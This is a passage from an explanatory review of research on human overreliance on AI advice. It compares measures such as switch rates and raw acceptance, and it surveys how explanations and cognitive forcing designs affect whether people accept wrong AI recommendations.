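In the pooled data, people took 34% of correct advice (the hit rate) and 20% of wrong advice (the false alarm rate). The measure d′ is the difference between these rates after each is converted to a position on the normal curve, so it is 0 for someone who takes correct and wrong advice equally often. The measure c captures bias, and a value above 0 means a tendency to reject advice. The pooled rates give a d′ of about 0.4 and a c of about 0.6, which means people in these experiments were both poor at recognizing good advice and too reluctant to change their minds. A person who took 69% of correct advice and 31% of wrong advice would have a d′ of 1 and no bias.

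Like any RSR, the 80% figure excludes cases in which the person made the same mistake as the AI from the start. The AI was wrong in about 23 of every 100 cases, and in about 10 of those the person's initial answer was also wrong. In another two or three, people gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one, so the final answer matched the wrong advice in 12 or 13 of the 23 cases. The raw acceptance rate was therefore roughly 55%, although the switch rate was only 20%.

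### Estimating switches without a first answer

In six of the ten datasets, the same people judged the same cases with and without advice, so Berger and colleagues could count how many switched their answers. In the other four, some people got advice and others did not, so the researchers had to infer how many switched.

For each case, they estimated the switch rate, which is the share of people who changed to the AI's answer among those who would have disagreed with it without advice. They subtracted the share of people with advice who disagreed with the AI from the share of unaided people who did, then divided the difference by the unaided share. If 60% of unaided people disagree with the AI about a review but only 45% of people with advice do, the estimated switch rate is 15 / 60, or 25%. They averaged the rates over all cases, separately for correct and wrong advice. A case counted as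 zero if every unaided person agreed with the AI, or if the group with advice agreed with it less than the unaided group did.

This method is rough when few people judge each case. Each hotel review had only five answers from unaided workers, so a single answer shifts the share by 20 percentage points. People with advice will sometimes seem to move toward the AI, and sometimes away from it, by chance alone. Counting movements away as zero rather than as negative numbers raises the estimated switch rate, while counting cases of unanimous agreement as zero lowers it.

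The news headline dataset probably overstates how often participants rejected wrong advice. The AI was ChatGPT 3.5, which often answered that it was unsure whether a headline was true. Berger and colleagues followed the original researchers in counting these answers as wrong, and they make up about 13 of the 19 headlines counted as AI errors. Participants who kept their own answer on these headlines were counted as rejecting wrong advice, even though the AI had only said it was unsure.

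The endoscopists judged each video alone, then judged it again with advice at least two weeks later. Some of them would probably have changed a few diagnoses without any advice, and the analysis would count any such change toward the AI's answer as a switch.

### Using a second person to break ties

Because people make poor use of advice, Berger and colleagues propose a procedure without it, called a hybrid confirmation tree. A person and an AI judge each case independently. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who also has not seen the AI's answer, decides between them.

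Suppose each person is right 70% of the time and the AI 80%, and that they make their mistakes independently. The final answer is right in three situations:

- The first person and the AI are both right: 70% × 80% = 56%
- The first person is right, the AI is wrong, and the second person is right: 70% × 20% × 70% = 9.8%
- The first person is wrong, the AI is right, and the second person is right: 30% × 80% × 70% = 16.8%

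The total is 82.6%, which is better than the AI alone. The procedure needs the second person in 38% of cases.

Berger and colleagues simulated the procedure with the answers that people in the ten datasets had given without advice, trying every possible pair of people. The procedure was more accurate than giving people advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points and by about 4.5 points on average.

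The gain came entirely from cases when the AI was right. After a disagreement, the second person sided with a correct AI 71% of the time, while people who received correct advice took it only 34% of the time. But the second person rejected a wrong AI only 47% of the time, compared with 80% for people who received wrong advice. When the AI was wrong, the procedure was about 12 points less accurate than ordinary advice. Someone who mainly wants to catch the AI's errors might therefore prefer ordinary advice, even though it leads to more mistakes overall.

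The main drawback is the time required of the second person. Disagreements required a second person in 20% of cases for expert endoscopists and 49% for hotel reviews. Berger and colleagues suggest giving this role to senior staff, who would see only the disputed cases. In their simulations, a high-performing second person raised accuracy by 6 to 17 points compared with AI advice, depending on the skill of the first person, while a low-performing one reduced it by 1 to 3 points.

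The procedure also fails when people know almost nothing about the task, because a second person who is guessing cannot reliably settle a disagreement. On hotel reviews, where unaided workers were barely better than chance, the procedure was about 6 points less accurate than showing workers the AI's verdict with a statement of its accuracy.

### Overreliance that costs money

Participants in most of these experiments had little to lose. Lai and Tan's workers, for example, missed a two-cent bonus if they gave a wrong answer about a hotel review. In *Trust and reliance on AI*, Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck (2024) studied advice in a game played for money, in which one person's decision also affected others.

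The same three researchers had set out their plan in a conference abstract, *Overtrust in Algorithms* (2023). In each round, one player would either keep a sum of money or give all of it to a partner. The researchers would triple any money given, and the partner would keep everything or return half. In one round, the first player would also receive advice based on the partner's earlier decisions and labeled as coming from either an AI or an expert.

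Nobody can know whether such advice is right until the partner has acted, so the researchers planned to look for people who followed advice that seemed to go against good sense. They would judge whether it did by the players' own intuitions and by what a control group did with the same information but no advice.

Klingbeil and colleagues found that simply knowing that advice came from an AI made people overrely on it. They followed it even when it contradicted both the available information and their own assessment. This often left them worse off and had undesired effects on other people.

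A rate from this kind of game would not be comparable with the others, because advice that seems foolish can turn out to be right. But the experiment does address the objection that people accept bad advice only when nothing is at stake.

### Why the rates differ

Most published raw acceptance rates are far above the pooled switch rate of 20%. Examples include the rates in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment with photographs of meals, in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, on advice involving more than one kind of data, and in a 2022 study that used predicted outcomes as explanations. The table also includes the rates calculated above.

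| Task or type of advice | Participants | AI accuracy | Options | Design | Measure | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meals, simple explanations (Buçinca and colleagues) | Lay | 75% | About 10 | Concurrent | Raw acceptance | 64% |
| Meals, cognitive forcing (Buçinca and colleagues) | Lay | 75% | About 10 | Mixed | Raw acceptance | 48% |
| Multimodal advice (*When Modalities (Dis)Agree*) | – | – | – | – | Raw acceptance | 56% to 65% |
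| Predicted outcomes as explanations (2022 study) | – | – | – | – | Raw acceptance | About 71% |
| Hotel reviews, highlighted words (Lai and Tan) | 80 lay | 87% | 2 | Concurrent | Raw acceptance | About 74% |
| Hotel reviews, no explanations (Schemmer and colleagues) | Lay | – | 2 | Sequential | Switch rate, wrong advice | About 28% |
| Re-arrest (Fogliato and colleagues) | 531 lay | 66% | 2 | Both | Raw acceptance | About 62% |
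| Re-arrest (Fogliato and colleagues) | 271 lay | 66% | 2 | Sequential | Switch rate, all advice | About 18% |
| Ten datasets (Berger and colleagues) | 1,229, including 150 doctors | 52% to 87% | Mostly 2 | Mixed | Raw acceptance | About 55% |
| Ten datasets (Berger and colleagues) | 1,229, including 150 doctors | 52% to 87% | Mostly 2 | Mixed | Switch rate, wrong advice | 20% |

The overreliance rate depends most on how it is measured. In the re-arrest experiment and the pooled analysis, the same people have a rate of about 20% by one measure and about 60% by the other.

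The two hotel-review experiments found rates of 74% and 28%, a difference of 46 percentage points. Unaided people do little better than chance on these reviews, so about half of Lai and Tan's workers would probably have answered wrongly without seeing the model's answer. Their raw rate of 74% then implies a switch rate of about 48% among the remaining workers. The choice of measure therefore accounts for about 26 of the 46 points.

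Some of the remaining 20 points may come from the design, because Schemmer and colleagues asked participants for a first answer, and people may be reluctant to abandon an answer they have given. But their participants also saw no highlighted words, so the comparison does not isolate the design's effect. In the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, cognitive forcing, which included asking for a first answer, lowered the rate. In the re-arrest experiment, however, answering first had no effect on the raw rate.

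Task difficulty affects the raw acceptance rate because it changes how many people would make the AI's mistake unaided. At a switch rate of 20%, the raw acceptance rate would be 28% on an easy task where 10% of people would make the mistake unaided, and about 66% on a task as hard as predicting re-arrest, where 57% would.

Difficulty may also affect the switch rate, since people who are unsure of their own answer have less reason to keep it. But people can often follow wrong advice even when it is easy to check. The students in Skitka's flight simulation followed 65% of the wrong instructions even though they had reliable gauges.

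How to interpret a raw rate also depends on the number of options, because answers match wrong advice by chance less often when there are more options. The 64% rate for meals is much stronger evidence that the advice misled people than the 62% rate for re-arrest, because 57% of workers' answers in the re-arrest experiment matched the model's errors even without the advice.

The raw acceptance rates in the table range from 48% to 74%, and the two switch rates for wrong advice are 20% and 28%. No single rate describes the literature, and averaging these figures would be meaningless. An analyst who wants to use one of them has to choose a measure first, then look for an experiment in which unaided people made the AI's mistakes about as often as the people the analyst has in mind would.

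## How explanations change the rate

Many AI systems give a reason with each recommendation, for example by highlighting the words that most influenced the model. In several experiments, these explanations made people accept more advice, whether it was right or wrong. Researchers had hoped that explanations would reduce overreliance, because people who saw that the model's reason made no sense would look harder at the case and reject the advice. Explanations have most clearly reduced overreliance when people could quickly see an error in them.

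In early experiments, people who saw explanations made more accurate decisions. But in experiments such as Lai and Tan's, the model was much more accurate than the participants, so anything that made them follow it more often would have raised their accuracy. A fairer test needs a model that is no more accurate than the people it advises.

### A model no better than its users

Bansal and colleagues set up such a test with 1,626 Mechanical Turk workers. Some judged beer or book reviews, and others answered law-school admission questions with four options each. The researchers picked 50 reviews of each kind so that their model was right on 84% of them. In pilot studies, unaided people had scored 87% on beer reviews and 85% on book reviews. The model was right on 65% of the 20 law-school questions, compared with 67% for unaided people. Each participant with AI advice therefore saw eight wrong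 recommendations if they judged reviews, or seven if they answered questions.

The pay discouraged blind agreement. Workers who judged reviews earned five cents for each correct answer, plus 50 cents if they got more than 90% right or a dollar if they got more than 95% right. Anyone who accepted every recommendation would have scored 84% and earned no bonus. Workers also learned after each answer whether it was correct.

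Some workers had no AI. The rest saw the model's recommendation and its confidence, such as 62.7%. One group saw only these, and the researchers used it as the baseline for the groups that also saw explanations. This baseline is stricter than one that shows only the recommendation, because people can already tell from a low confidence figure that the advice may be wrong.

Some explanations supported only the recommended answer. Others supported the model's top two answers, so people saw the case for both "positive" and "negative". Under an adaptive scheme, workers judging reviews saw both sides only when the model's confidence was below about 89%. The program LIME highlighted the words in each review that most influenced the model, but some workers instead saw phrases that a researcher had picked. For the law-school questions, a researcher wrote up to two sentences supporting each option,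 including the wrong ones.

Workers did better with the AI than without it, but no kind of explanation significantly improved their accuracy in any task over seeing only the AI's recommendation and confidence. On beer reviews, workers who saw only the recommendation and confidence were right 89% of the time, compared with 82% for unaided workers in the main experiment. Those who also saw an explanation of the recommended answer were right 88% of the time.

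Explaining the recommended answer made workers more accurate when the AI was right, but less accurate on beer reviews and law-school questions when it was wrong. For beer reviews, this means workers accepted more wrong advice, but on the law-school questions, some may instead have rejected the advice and chosen another wrong option.

Overall accuracy can hide a large increase in overreliance. For a two-option task and a model that is right with probability m:

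Change in accuracy = m × increase in acceptance of correct advice − (1 − m) × increase in acceptance of wrong advice

An explanation can make people accept more wrong advice while barely changing their overall accuracy, so anyone who looks only at accuracy can miss the effect. Suppose a model is right 84% of the time, and an explanation raises acceptance of correct advice by 2 percentage points and acceptance of wrong advice by 10. Accuracy gains 0.84 × 2 = 1.68 points from the first change and loses 0.16 × 10 = 1.60 from the second, a net rise of 0.08 points.

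Book reviews were the exception, with explanations of the recommended answer raising accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest this happened because most people could easily judge the reviews that the AI got wrong. After seeing a few obvious mistakes, they may have learned to ignore it. In a sample of written comments, 30% of those who judged book reviews said they mostly ignored the AI, compared with 23% for beer reviews and 11% for law-school questions. The tasks also differed in other ways, so this is only a possible explanation.

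Workers' comments also suggest why explanations did so little to expose errors. The researchers coded comments from about 330 workers who saw explanations. Of these, 138 mentioned using the explanations, but only 17 said they used them to check the AI's reasoning. Another 29 used the highlights to read faster, but a reader who stops at highlighted praise early in a review will miss a complaint at the end.

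Adaptive explanations, which added the case for a second answer when the AI's confidence was low, were meant to prevent this. They made workers agree with the AI less often in those cases, but did not make the final answers significantly more accurate. Workers who doubted a recommendation still had to find the right answer themselves. In each set of reviews, the AI also made one of its eight wrong recommendations with high confidence, and for that one the adaptive display showed only the case for the wrong answer.

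### Following the model in the wrong cases

Guo and colleagues reanalyzed the law-school data and found that workers' largest loss came from accepting the AI's answers in the wrong cases. Workers in every group also accepted its answers too often overall, but this added very little loss. Explanations did not significantly reduce either kind of loss. They therefore suggest designing explanations to show when the model tends to be right, as well as how it reached an answer.

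They also point out that an explanation gives an ideal decision-maker no new information. It is derived from the case and the recommendation, and an ideal decision-maker has already drawn every possible conclusion from both. Real people miss some of those conclusions, so an explanation can still help them if it makes the information easier to use.

### The cost of checking

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that overreliance is partly a choice, influenced by the effort of using an explanation. In their account, a person can solve the case alone, check the AI's answer or simply accept it, and tends to choose whichever seems to offer the most benefit for the effort. Other researchers had attributed overreliance to mental shortcuts or to the trust an explanation inspires.

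A simple example shows how this works. Suppose a correct answer earns 10 cents and the AI is right 80% of the time. Accepting every answer earns 8 cents per case on average and takes no effort. Someone who checks every answer, and always finds the right one when the AI is wrong, earns 10 cents. Checking is therefore worthwhile only if the effort seems to cost less than 2 cents:

Check if cost of checking < (1 − m) × value of a correct answer

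An explanation can change a person's decision by making the AI's advice easier to check. If checking the explanation takes as much effort as solving the case, people have no reason to use it. Vasconcelos and colleagues think this is why explanations failed in earlier experiments. In their view, judging whether a review was positive may have been too easy for an explanation to save any effort, while the arguments for the law-school answers were too complicated to be a useful shortcut.

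They tested the account with mazes. Participants had to choose which of four exits could be reached from the start, and a simulated AI suggested one. The mazes were 10 × 10, 25 × 25 or 50 × 50 squares, which the researchers called easy, medium and hard. Some participants also saw a highlighted path from the start to the suggested exit. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

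In the first experiment, 170 people saw only the AI's suggested exit, and another 170 also saw the highlighted path. Half of each group worked on 30 easy and medium mazes, six of them with wrong suggestions. The other half worked on 15 hard mazes, three with wrong suggestions. Everyone practiced with the AI beforehand and saw it make mistakes, but nobody learned during the main task whether their answers were right.

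Without a highlighted path, people accepted wrong suggestions far more often in medium mazes than in easy ones. Highlighting the path reduced overreliance in hard mazes, with an estimated effect of 1.74 (95% interval 0.89 to 2.76). The size of the estimates in these experiments implies a log-odds scale, which would mean the path cut the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion to about a sixth. A person who would otherwise accept 60% of wrong suggestions would then accept about 21%, with a plausible range of 9% to 38%. In an additional analysis, the path also raised overall accuracy in hard mazes, so it did not just make people more suspicious of all suggestions.

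The researchers found no clear effect in the easy and medium mazes, but this does not rule one out. For the easy condition, they used only mazes that all six testers had solved correctly, which left few mistakes for an explanation to prevent. The interval for easy mazes was wide enough to include a large effect in either direction. For medium mazes, the estimate favored the path, but the interval included zero.

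### How the form of the explanation matters

In the next experiment, another 170 people saw written directions, such as "left, left, up, right", instead of a highlighted path. Both described the same route, but people had to trace the directions through the maze one step at a time. The odds of accepting a wrong suggestion were about five times as high with the directions as with the highlighted path in the first experiment, in both medium and hard mazes. People with written directions accepted wrong suggestions about as often as people with no explanation.

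This is some of the best evidence for the cost-benefit account, because the two explanations contained the same information and differed mainly in how much work it took to use them. The directions did not raise overreliance, which is also evidence against the idea that any explanation makes people more trusting. Lai and Tan's experiment gives that idea some support, because even highlights on random words made people follow the model more often.

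Vasconcelos and colleagues then made the AI's mistakes more obvious in hard mazes. For 16 new participants, the highlighted path stopped at a wall. For another 15, the path changed color after crossing the wall. People whose path stopped did not clearly do better than those with ordinary highlights, but the overreliance rate was 0% among people who saw the color change.

This shows that people will reject advice they can see is wrong, but the rate comes from only 15 people, who each received three wrong suggestions. The color change was also an explanation that few real systems could provide. A program that can detect when a path crosses a wall could reject the path without asking anyone, so the harder problem is errors that the system can't detect.

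### Whether people will pay for less effort

The cost-benefit account also predicts that people will check more carefully when a correct answer is worth more. In the fourth experiment, 114 people each solved a set of hard mazes, with a bonus of one cent per correct answer on half of them and 50 cents on the other half. Participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the bonus was larger (estimated effect 0.93, interval 0.41 to 1.46). At that estimate, someone who would accept 60% of wrong suggestions for one cent would accept about 37% for 50 cents.

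Half of these participants saw highlighted paths, which again reduced overreliance. The estimated effect of 2.47 was larger than in the first experiment, although the intervals overlap. Each person saw only about two wrong suggestions at each level of pay, so individual rates are imprecise, but the comparison across the group supports the prediction.

The last experiment measured how much pay 76 people would give up for the explanations. They could earn 100 credits for solving a maze with only the AI's suggestion, or 50 for solving it with an explanation as well. The offer for using the explanation rose each time they turned it down and fell each time they took it. After five choices, the difference between 100 credits and the latest offer was used as the amount the person would give up.

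People gave up about 17 more credits for highlighted paths in medium mazes than in easy ones, and about 19 more for highlighted paths than for written directions. These amounts are small, since 100 credits were worth 10 cents in a medium maze and 5 cents in an easy one. The experiment measured what people preferred, not whether they caught mistakes. But highlighted paths, which they preferred to written directions, also reduced overreliance.

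The same account implies that people have little reason to check a very accurate AI unless a mistake would have serious consequences or checking takes almost no effort. If the AI is right 99% of the time and a correct answer earns 10 cents, checking an answer is worth only a tenth of a cent on average.

### Why mazes may be a special case

A reader can check a maze path completely by seeing whether it reaches the exit without crossing a wall. The highlighted words in a review show what influenced the model, but they don't allow the same kind of check, because a reader still has to judge whether they represent the whole review. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that such highlights give incomplete information and that their own simulated explanations were better than real systems can usually offer.

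*You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* (Zhang, Buchner and colleagues, 2024) found that explanations based on features of the case reduced overreliance for easy decisions but not for hard ones, whereas explanations in the maze experiments helped with hard cases. The difference may be whether people can check the explanation without knowing the answer. A person can check a path through a large maze even if they couldn't have found it themselves. If checking a feature-based explanation requires knowing the answer, as the paper's title suggests, people can do it only in cases they could have solved anyway.

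Task difficulty alone therefore cannot predict whether an explanation will help. That depends on how much easier it is to check the explanation than to solve the case. Explanations have also helped in tasks other than mazes. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar in short texts with suggestions from an AI. Those who got a full explanation accepted fewer wrong suggestions than those who got none. In this task, many people can check the stated reason against the sentence in front of them.

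### More detail without better checking

Explanations can also increase reliance if they describe the system's reasoning without helping people check it. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 240 people in Germany and Austria judged whether used-car prices were reasonable or too high. Each person saw 16 advertisements with photographs and technical details, and received advice from the language model GPT-5.1 that was right 75% of the time.

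Everyone saw the model's overall verdict. Some also saw two separate verdicts, one that the model had reached from the photographs and one from the technical details. Some saw written explanations, and some saw both additions. The results for each group were:

| Display | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict only | 68% | 56% | 61.8% |
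| With separate verdicts | 72% | 64% | 63.1% |
| With an explanation | 72% | 60% | 63.9% |
| With separate verdicts and explanations | 77% | 65% | 66.9% |

People with the most detailed display made the most correct decisions but also accepted the most wrong advice. They did better mainly because they agreed more often with the model, which was right 75% of the time. They still made fewer correct decisions than they would have by accepting all of its advice.

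Signal detection gives the same picture. Over all trials, d′, the measure of how well people distinguish correct from wrong advice, was about 0.3 with the basic display and 0.4 with the most detailed one. The response bias c went from about −0.3 to −0.6, a clear shift toward accepting advice. (These figures include cases in which people would have agreed with the model anyway, so they are not comparable with the pooled figures from Berger and colleagues.)

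Explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. Acceptance of wrong advice also rose, from 60.0% to 62.3%, but that difference could be due to chance. The experiment did not show that the effect of explanations depended on whether the advice was right, so it is not evidence that they helped people spot mistakes. Separate verdicts significantly raised acceptance of both correct and wrong advice.

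Seeing separate verdicts raised acceptance of wrong advice from 62.5% to 75.0% when the verdicts agreed, but made almost no difference when they disagreed. The researchers had arranged for the model to be equally accurate in both cases, so agreement was no sign that the advice was right. Participants seem to have treated the verdicts as a second opinion, even though both came from the same model, which could make the same mistake twice.

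### Forecasts and examples

Some systems explain advice by forecasting the outcome of each option. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues, 2022) tested such forecasts with 121 people who decided whether to lend money to 12 applicants. The AI's advice was wrong for four of the applicants. One group saw only the advice, another saw which features of a loan most influenced the model's output, and another saw the predicted profit or loss from each choice.

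People who saw the forecasts accepted 70.9% of wrong advice, compared with 62.0% for those with no explanation and 62.5% for those who saw the important features. The sample was small, and the differences between the groups could easily be due to chance (p = 0.14). Most of the apparent increase came from advice to turn an applicant down. People followed 80.6% of these recommendations when they came with a forecast loss and 70.7% when they came with no explanation. Jakubik and colleagues had expected this because people tend to dislike losses more than they like gains of the same size.

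A forecast like this can make a recommendation more persuasive, but it gives the person no independent way to check it. The model recommends whichever choice has the higher predicted earnings, so the forecast always supports the recommendation. If the model overestimates the risk of a loan, its forecast will be wrong in the same direction.

Examples can mislead people in a different way. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, 274 people identified birds in photographs, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was right in seven of 12 cases. Some saw highlights on the parts of the image that influenced the AI, some saw two similar photographs from its training data, and some saw similar photographs with highlights.

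| Explanation | RAIR (switched to correct advice) | RSR (kept a right answer) | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.1% | 88.8% | 66.9% |
| Highlights | 33.1% | 83.7% | 65.5% |
| Examples | 49.0% | 79.3% | 65.4% |
| Examples with highlights | 50.4% | 72.7% | 63.4% |

When the AI was wrong, people with no explanation gave up about 11% of their right answers, while those who saw examples with highlights gave up about 27%. The exact figures are less reliable because the researchers assigned a rate of 50% to participants who had never disagreed with the AI, but the difference between explanations with and without examples was statistically significant.

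The second part of the experiment shows that an explanation can help people predict a model's answers without helping them catch its mistakes. Participants used the explanations to guess which bird the AI would name in new photographs. When the AI was wrong, people with good examples guessed its answer about 34 percentage points more often than people with good highlights. But examples also made people more likely to give up right answers for the AI's wrong ones. A photograph of a similar bird can make a mistaken identification look reasonable, especially to someone who does not know which details distinguish the species.

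### The average effect

Experiments on explanations have produced varied results, so Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) combined them to estimate an average effect in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. Of the 393 records they started with, nine papers met their criteria. All nine reported accuracy on classification tasks and assigned different people to different conditions.

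People who had AI advice with explanations did better than people with no AI by an average of 0.59 standard deviations, but this figure combines the effects of the advice and the explanation. Eleven comparisons between advice with and without explanations, covering 999 observations, measured the effect of the explanation alone. The average difference was 0.07 standard deviations (95% interval −0.15 to 0.30), which was not statistically significant.

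The average does not rule out large effects in individual studies. The researchers estimated that the true effect in another study could be anywhere from −0.59 to 0.74, which includes both considerable harm and considerable benefit. They also defined explanations broadly. In several experiments they counted a confidence score as an explanation, including the score that Bansal and colleagues had used in their condition without explanations.

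The meta-analysis also measured accuracy, not overreliance. As the formula above shows, an explanation that makes people accept more of both correct and incorrect advice can raise the overreliance rate while leaving accuracy unchanged. An average effect near zero therefore doesn't show that explanations are harmless when people are expected to catch the AI's errors.

### When an explanation helps

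An explanation is likely to reduce overreliance if it lets people spot an error with less effort than solving the case themselves. It has to look different when the advice is wrong, and people have to be able to notice the difference without already knowing the answer. A maze route drawn through a wall meets both requirements. A forecast from the model that gave the advice fails the first because it supports the advice whether or not the advice is right. Examples of similar birds may fail the second for people who cannot tell the species apart.

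Explanations probably have to make checking the AI's answer much easier before they reduce overreliance. Tracing a highlighted path should take less effort than solving a medium maze, yet highlighting clearly reduced overreliance only in hard mazes. People also need a reason to check, which is why the bonus mattered.

An explanation can cut the overreliance rate sharply and still leave many wrong decisions, because a person who spots an error may still have to find the right answer. Someone who sees a path go through a wall knows that the path is wrong but not which exit is right. Likewise, in Fok and Weld's example, two people recognize every error but reach different accuracies.

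Some AI predictions are almost impossible to check when the decision is made. If a model predicts that a defendant will be re-arrested, highlighting the features behind the prediction might reveal an obvious fault, such as a wrong age or someone else's criminal record, but it cannot show whether the defendant will be re-arrested. Written reasons from language models may also sound convincing without being any easier to verify.

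A designer can test an explanation before using it by giving people a mix of right and wrong recommendations and recording how quickly and how often they spot the wrong ones. A second group can solve the same cases without help, for comparison. If checking a recommendation takes as long as solving the case, or if people cannot tell right recommendations from wrong ones, the explanation is unlikely to reduce overreliance and may well increase it.

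## Making people think before they accept advice

An explanation can help people notice an error only if they examine it, and many don't. Instead of improving the explanation, a designer can add a cognitive forcing function, which is meant to make people think before they accept advice. Buçinca and colleagues borrowed the method and its name from medicine, where doctors use it to avoid diagnostic errors.

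### From diagnosis to AI advice

Doctors often reach a wrong diagnosis because they put the facts together badly, not because they lack knowledge. For example, a doctor might stop looking after finding one illness that fits. Medical schools try to prevent this by teaching doctors about common biases. Cognitive forcing is used later, while the doctor is making the decision. It may be a checklist, a diagnostic time-out (a pause to reconsider) or a requirement to explicitly rule out an alternative. Buçinca and colleagues cite evidence that such methods improve diagnoses more than teaching does.

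The idea is based on dual-process theory, which divides thinking into a fast, automatic kind (System 1) and a slow, deliberate kind (System 2). People mostly use System 1 because it takes less effort. It usually works well, and experts depend on it to recognize familiar patterns, but it leads to predictable mistakes.

Buçinca and colleagues suspect that people form a general impression of how competent the AI is and follow its advice accordingly, instead of evaluating each recommendation. An explanation may strengthen that impression even if nobody checks its content. A forcing function is supposed to interrupt this habit and engage System 2, the slow, deliberate kind of thinking.

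The researchers tested three forcing designs in their experiment with photographs of meals. The "on demand" design hid the advice until the participant clicked a button, because people sometimes resist advice they did not ask for. In the "update" design, participants answered alone, then saw the advice and could revise their answer. The researchers hoped disagreement with the AI would make people curious about its reasons. The "wait" design showed a message for 30 seconds saying the AI was processing the image. During the delay, participants might form their own idea to compare with the advice.

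For comparison, two other designs showed the advice and its explanation immediately, and one also stated the AI's confidence whenever it was low. A third version had no AI. The analysis covered 199 Mechanical Turk workers, most of whom used a different design in each of their two blocks of meals.

### Results on wrong advice

When the AI was wrong, participants' answers were distributed as follows (a complete answer includes the substitute as well as the ingredient to remove):

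| Outcome | Immediate explanation | Cognitive forcing | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed the right ingredient | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Removed the ingredient the AI advised | 64% | 48% | – |
| Removed another wrong ingredient | 27% | 26% | – |
| Complete answer right | 3% | 9% | 18% |
| Complete answer matched the AI's | 30% | 26% | – |
| Another wrong complete answer | 68% | 65% | – |

Making people think before they accepted advice lowered acceptance of the wrong ingredient by a statistically significant 16 percentage points. It also recovered 19 of the 41 percentage points of accuracy that people lost by seeing wrong advice. These participants still did much worse than those who had no AI.

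The fall from 30% to 26% in how often participants gave the AI's complete answer could easily be due to chance. But this measure misses many people whom the advice misled. When explanations appeared immediately, participants removed the wrong ingredient as advised in 64% of cases but gave the AI's complete answer in only 30%. In the other 34%, they removed the wrong ingredient but chose a different substitute from the AI's, which counts as their own error. The result for the ingredient is therefore the better guide to how often people accepted bad advice.

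Across all meals, forcing did not make people more accurate than immediate explanations did. Participants removed the right ingredient 57% of the time with forcing and 56% with immediate explanations. People without AI did so 42% of the time, and participants would have reached 75% by always following the AI.

These averages imply that forcing lowered accuracy on the meals where the AI was right. If overall accuracy without forcing was 56%, and accuracy on the quarter of meals with wrong advice was 8%, accuracy on the rest must have been about 72%. The same calculation gives 67% with forcing. So forcing seems to have made people reject about five more correct recommendations in every 100, although this difference is within the margin of error.

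### What the meal experiment leaves open

Every design with advice also had explanations. Buçinca and colleagues wanted forcing to make people engage with those explanations, but it may only have made them look more closely at the meal. Testing forcing without explanations could have distinguished these effects. In the on-demand design, people who never clicked the button saw no AI advice for that meal, so some of the improvement may come from people not seeing the advice. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest another reason, that forcing made the task harder, which would fit their view that people weigh effort against benefit when deciding whether to rely on AI.

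The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, but the experiment could have detected only large differences. Roughly 44 people used each of the five designs, and each person saw three wrong recommendations, which yielded about 130 decisions about wrong advice per design and 663 in total. The experiment therefore can't establish whether a 30-second delay works as well as asking for a first answer.

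The evidence is mixed for the researchers' claim that people disliked the designs that best protected them from wrong advice. Participants rated forcing designs as significantly more complex than immediate explanations (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). They were slightly less willing to use forcing designs frequently (3.62 against 3.78), but that difference was not significant. They found the task equally difficult with both.

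The stronger evidence is that participants who trusted and liked a system more did worse when its advice was wrong. But they gave their ratings after finishing a block of meals, so catching the AI's mistakes may have lowered the ratings. The correlation therefore may not mean that unpopular designs make people catch errors.

Buçinca and colleagues also worried that forcing would mostly help people who already like to think. They measured "need for cognition", the enjoyment of mental effort, with a four-item questionnaire and split participants at the median. Acceptance of the wrong ingredient fell from 77% to 57% among high scorers and from 50% to 37% among low scorers. Only the drop among high scorers was significant. The researchers concluded that forcing might widen the gap between the two groups.

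That conclusion is tentative because they tested each group separately and did not show that the benefit differed between them. Accuracy on wrong advice rose by similar amounts, 21 points for high scorers and 17 for low scorers. High scorers, the people who enjoy thinking, also accepted more wrong advice to begin with. Low scorers were misled less often partly because they made more unrelated mistakes, removing some other wrong ingredient 38% of the time.

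The results matter for how researchers test explanations. Some experiments ask participants to predict a model's answer rather than make a decision with its help. Buçinca and colleagues consider this a strong form of cognitive forcing, because participants can't do it without paying attention to the model. They expect such tasks to make explanations look more useful than they are in practice.

### When forcing makes no difference

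Thinking first can protect people from wrong advice only if it leads them to a better answer than the AI's. In the re-arrest experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, answering before seeing the AI's advice made no difference. People there already shared most of the model's mistakes, so they had few correct answers to keep. People who judged meals without the AI were right about half the time on the cases it got wrong, so thinking first had much more room to help.

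Forcing people to think before they accept advice can also fail because they already reject most of the bad advice. In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*, Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2024) asked 34 employees of a large multinational company to reply to questions about topics such as leave and travel policy. Each person wrote eight replies, using a company document of about 550 words and a reply suggested by a language model. Four of the suggestions contained hallucinations, or information the model had made up.

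The researchers assigned each employee one forcing design and used it in only some of the tasks. Some employees had to write their own reply before seeing the AI's. Others had to read the document first, and the rest saw the document with passages highlighted. (Highlighting is an odd choice for a forcing function, since it gives people less to read, and one employee complained that it nearly always marked the wrong passage.)

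Replies met an average of 4.3 of six quality criteria when the AI's suggestion was wrong and 5.8 when it was right. None of the forcing designs significantly reduced this gap. With about 11 people per design, the experiment may have been too small to detect a moderate benefit. There was also little overreliance to prevent, because employees used any part of a hallucinated suggestion in only 13% of cases, compared with 92% for correct ones.

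Ashktorab and colleagues noticed a new kind of mistake. Some employees wrote a correct reply and then added the AI's text to the end, even when the two contradicted each other. People who disagree with the AI in a multiple-choice task have to pick one answer, but in a written reply they can include both. Writing a good answer first therefore does not prevent them from including the AI's error.

Forcing may also have affected later behavior. In tasks without forcing, employees who had to write their own reply in other tasks used the AI's text 61% of the time, compared with 42% in the highlighting group. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.09), but the researchers suggest that people were compensating for their earlier effort.

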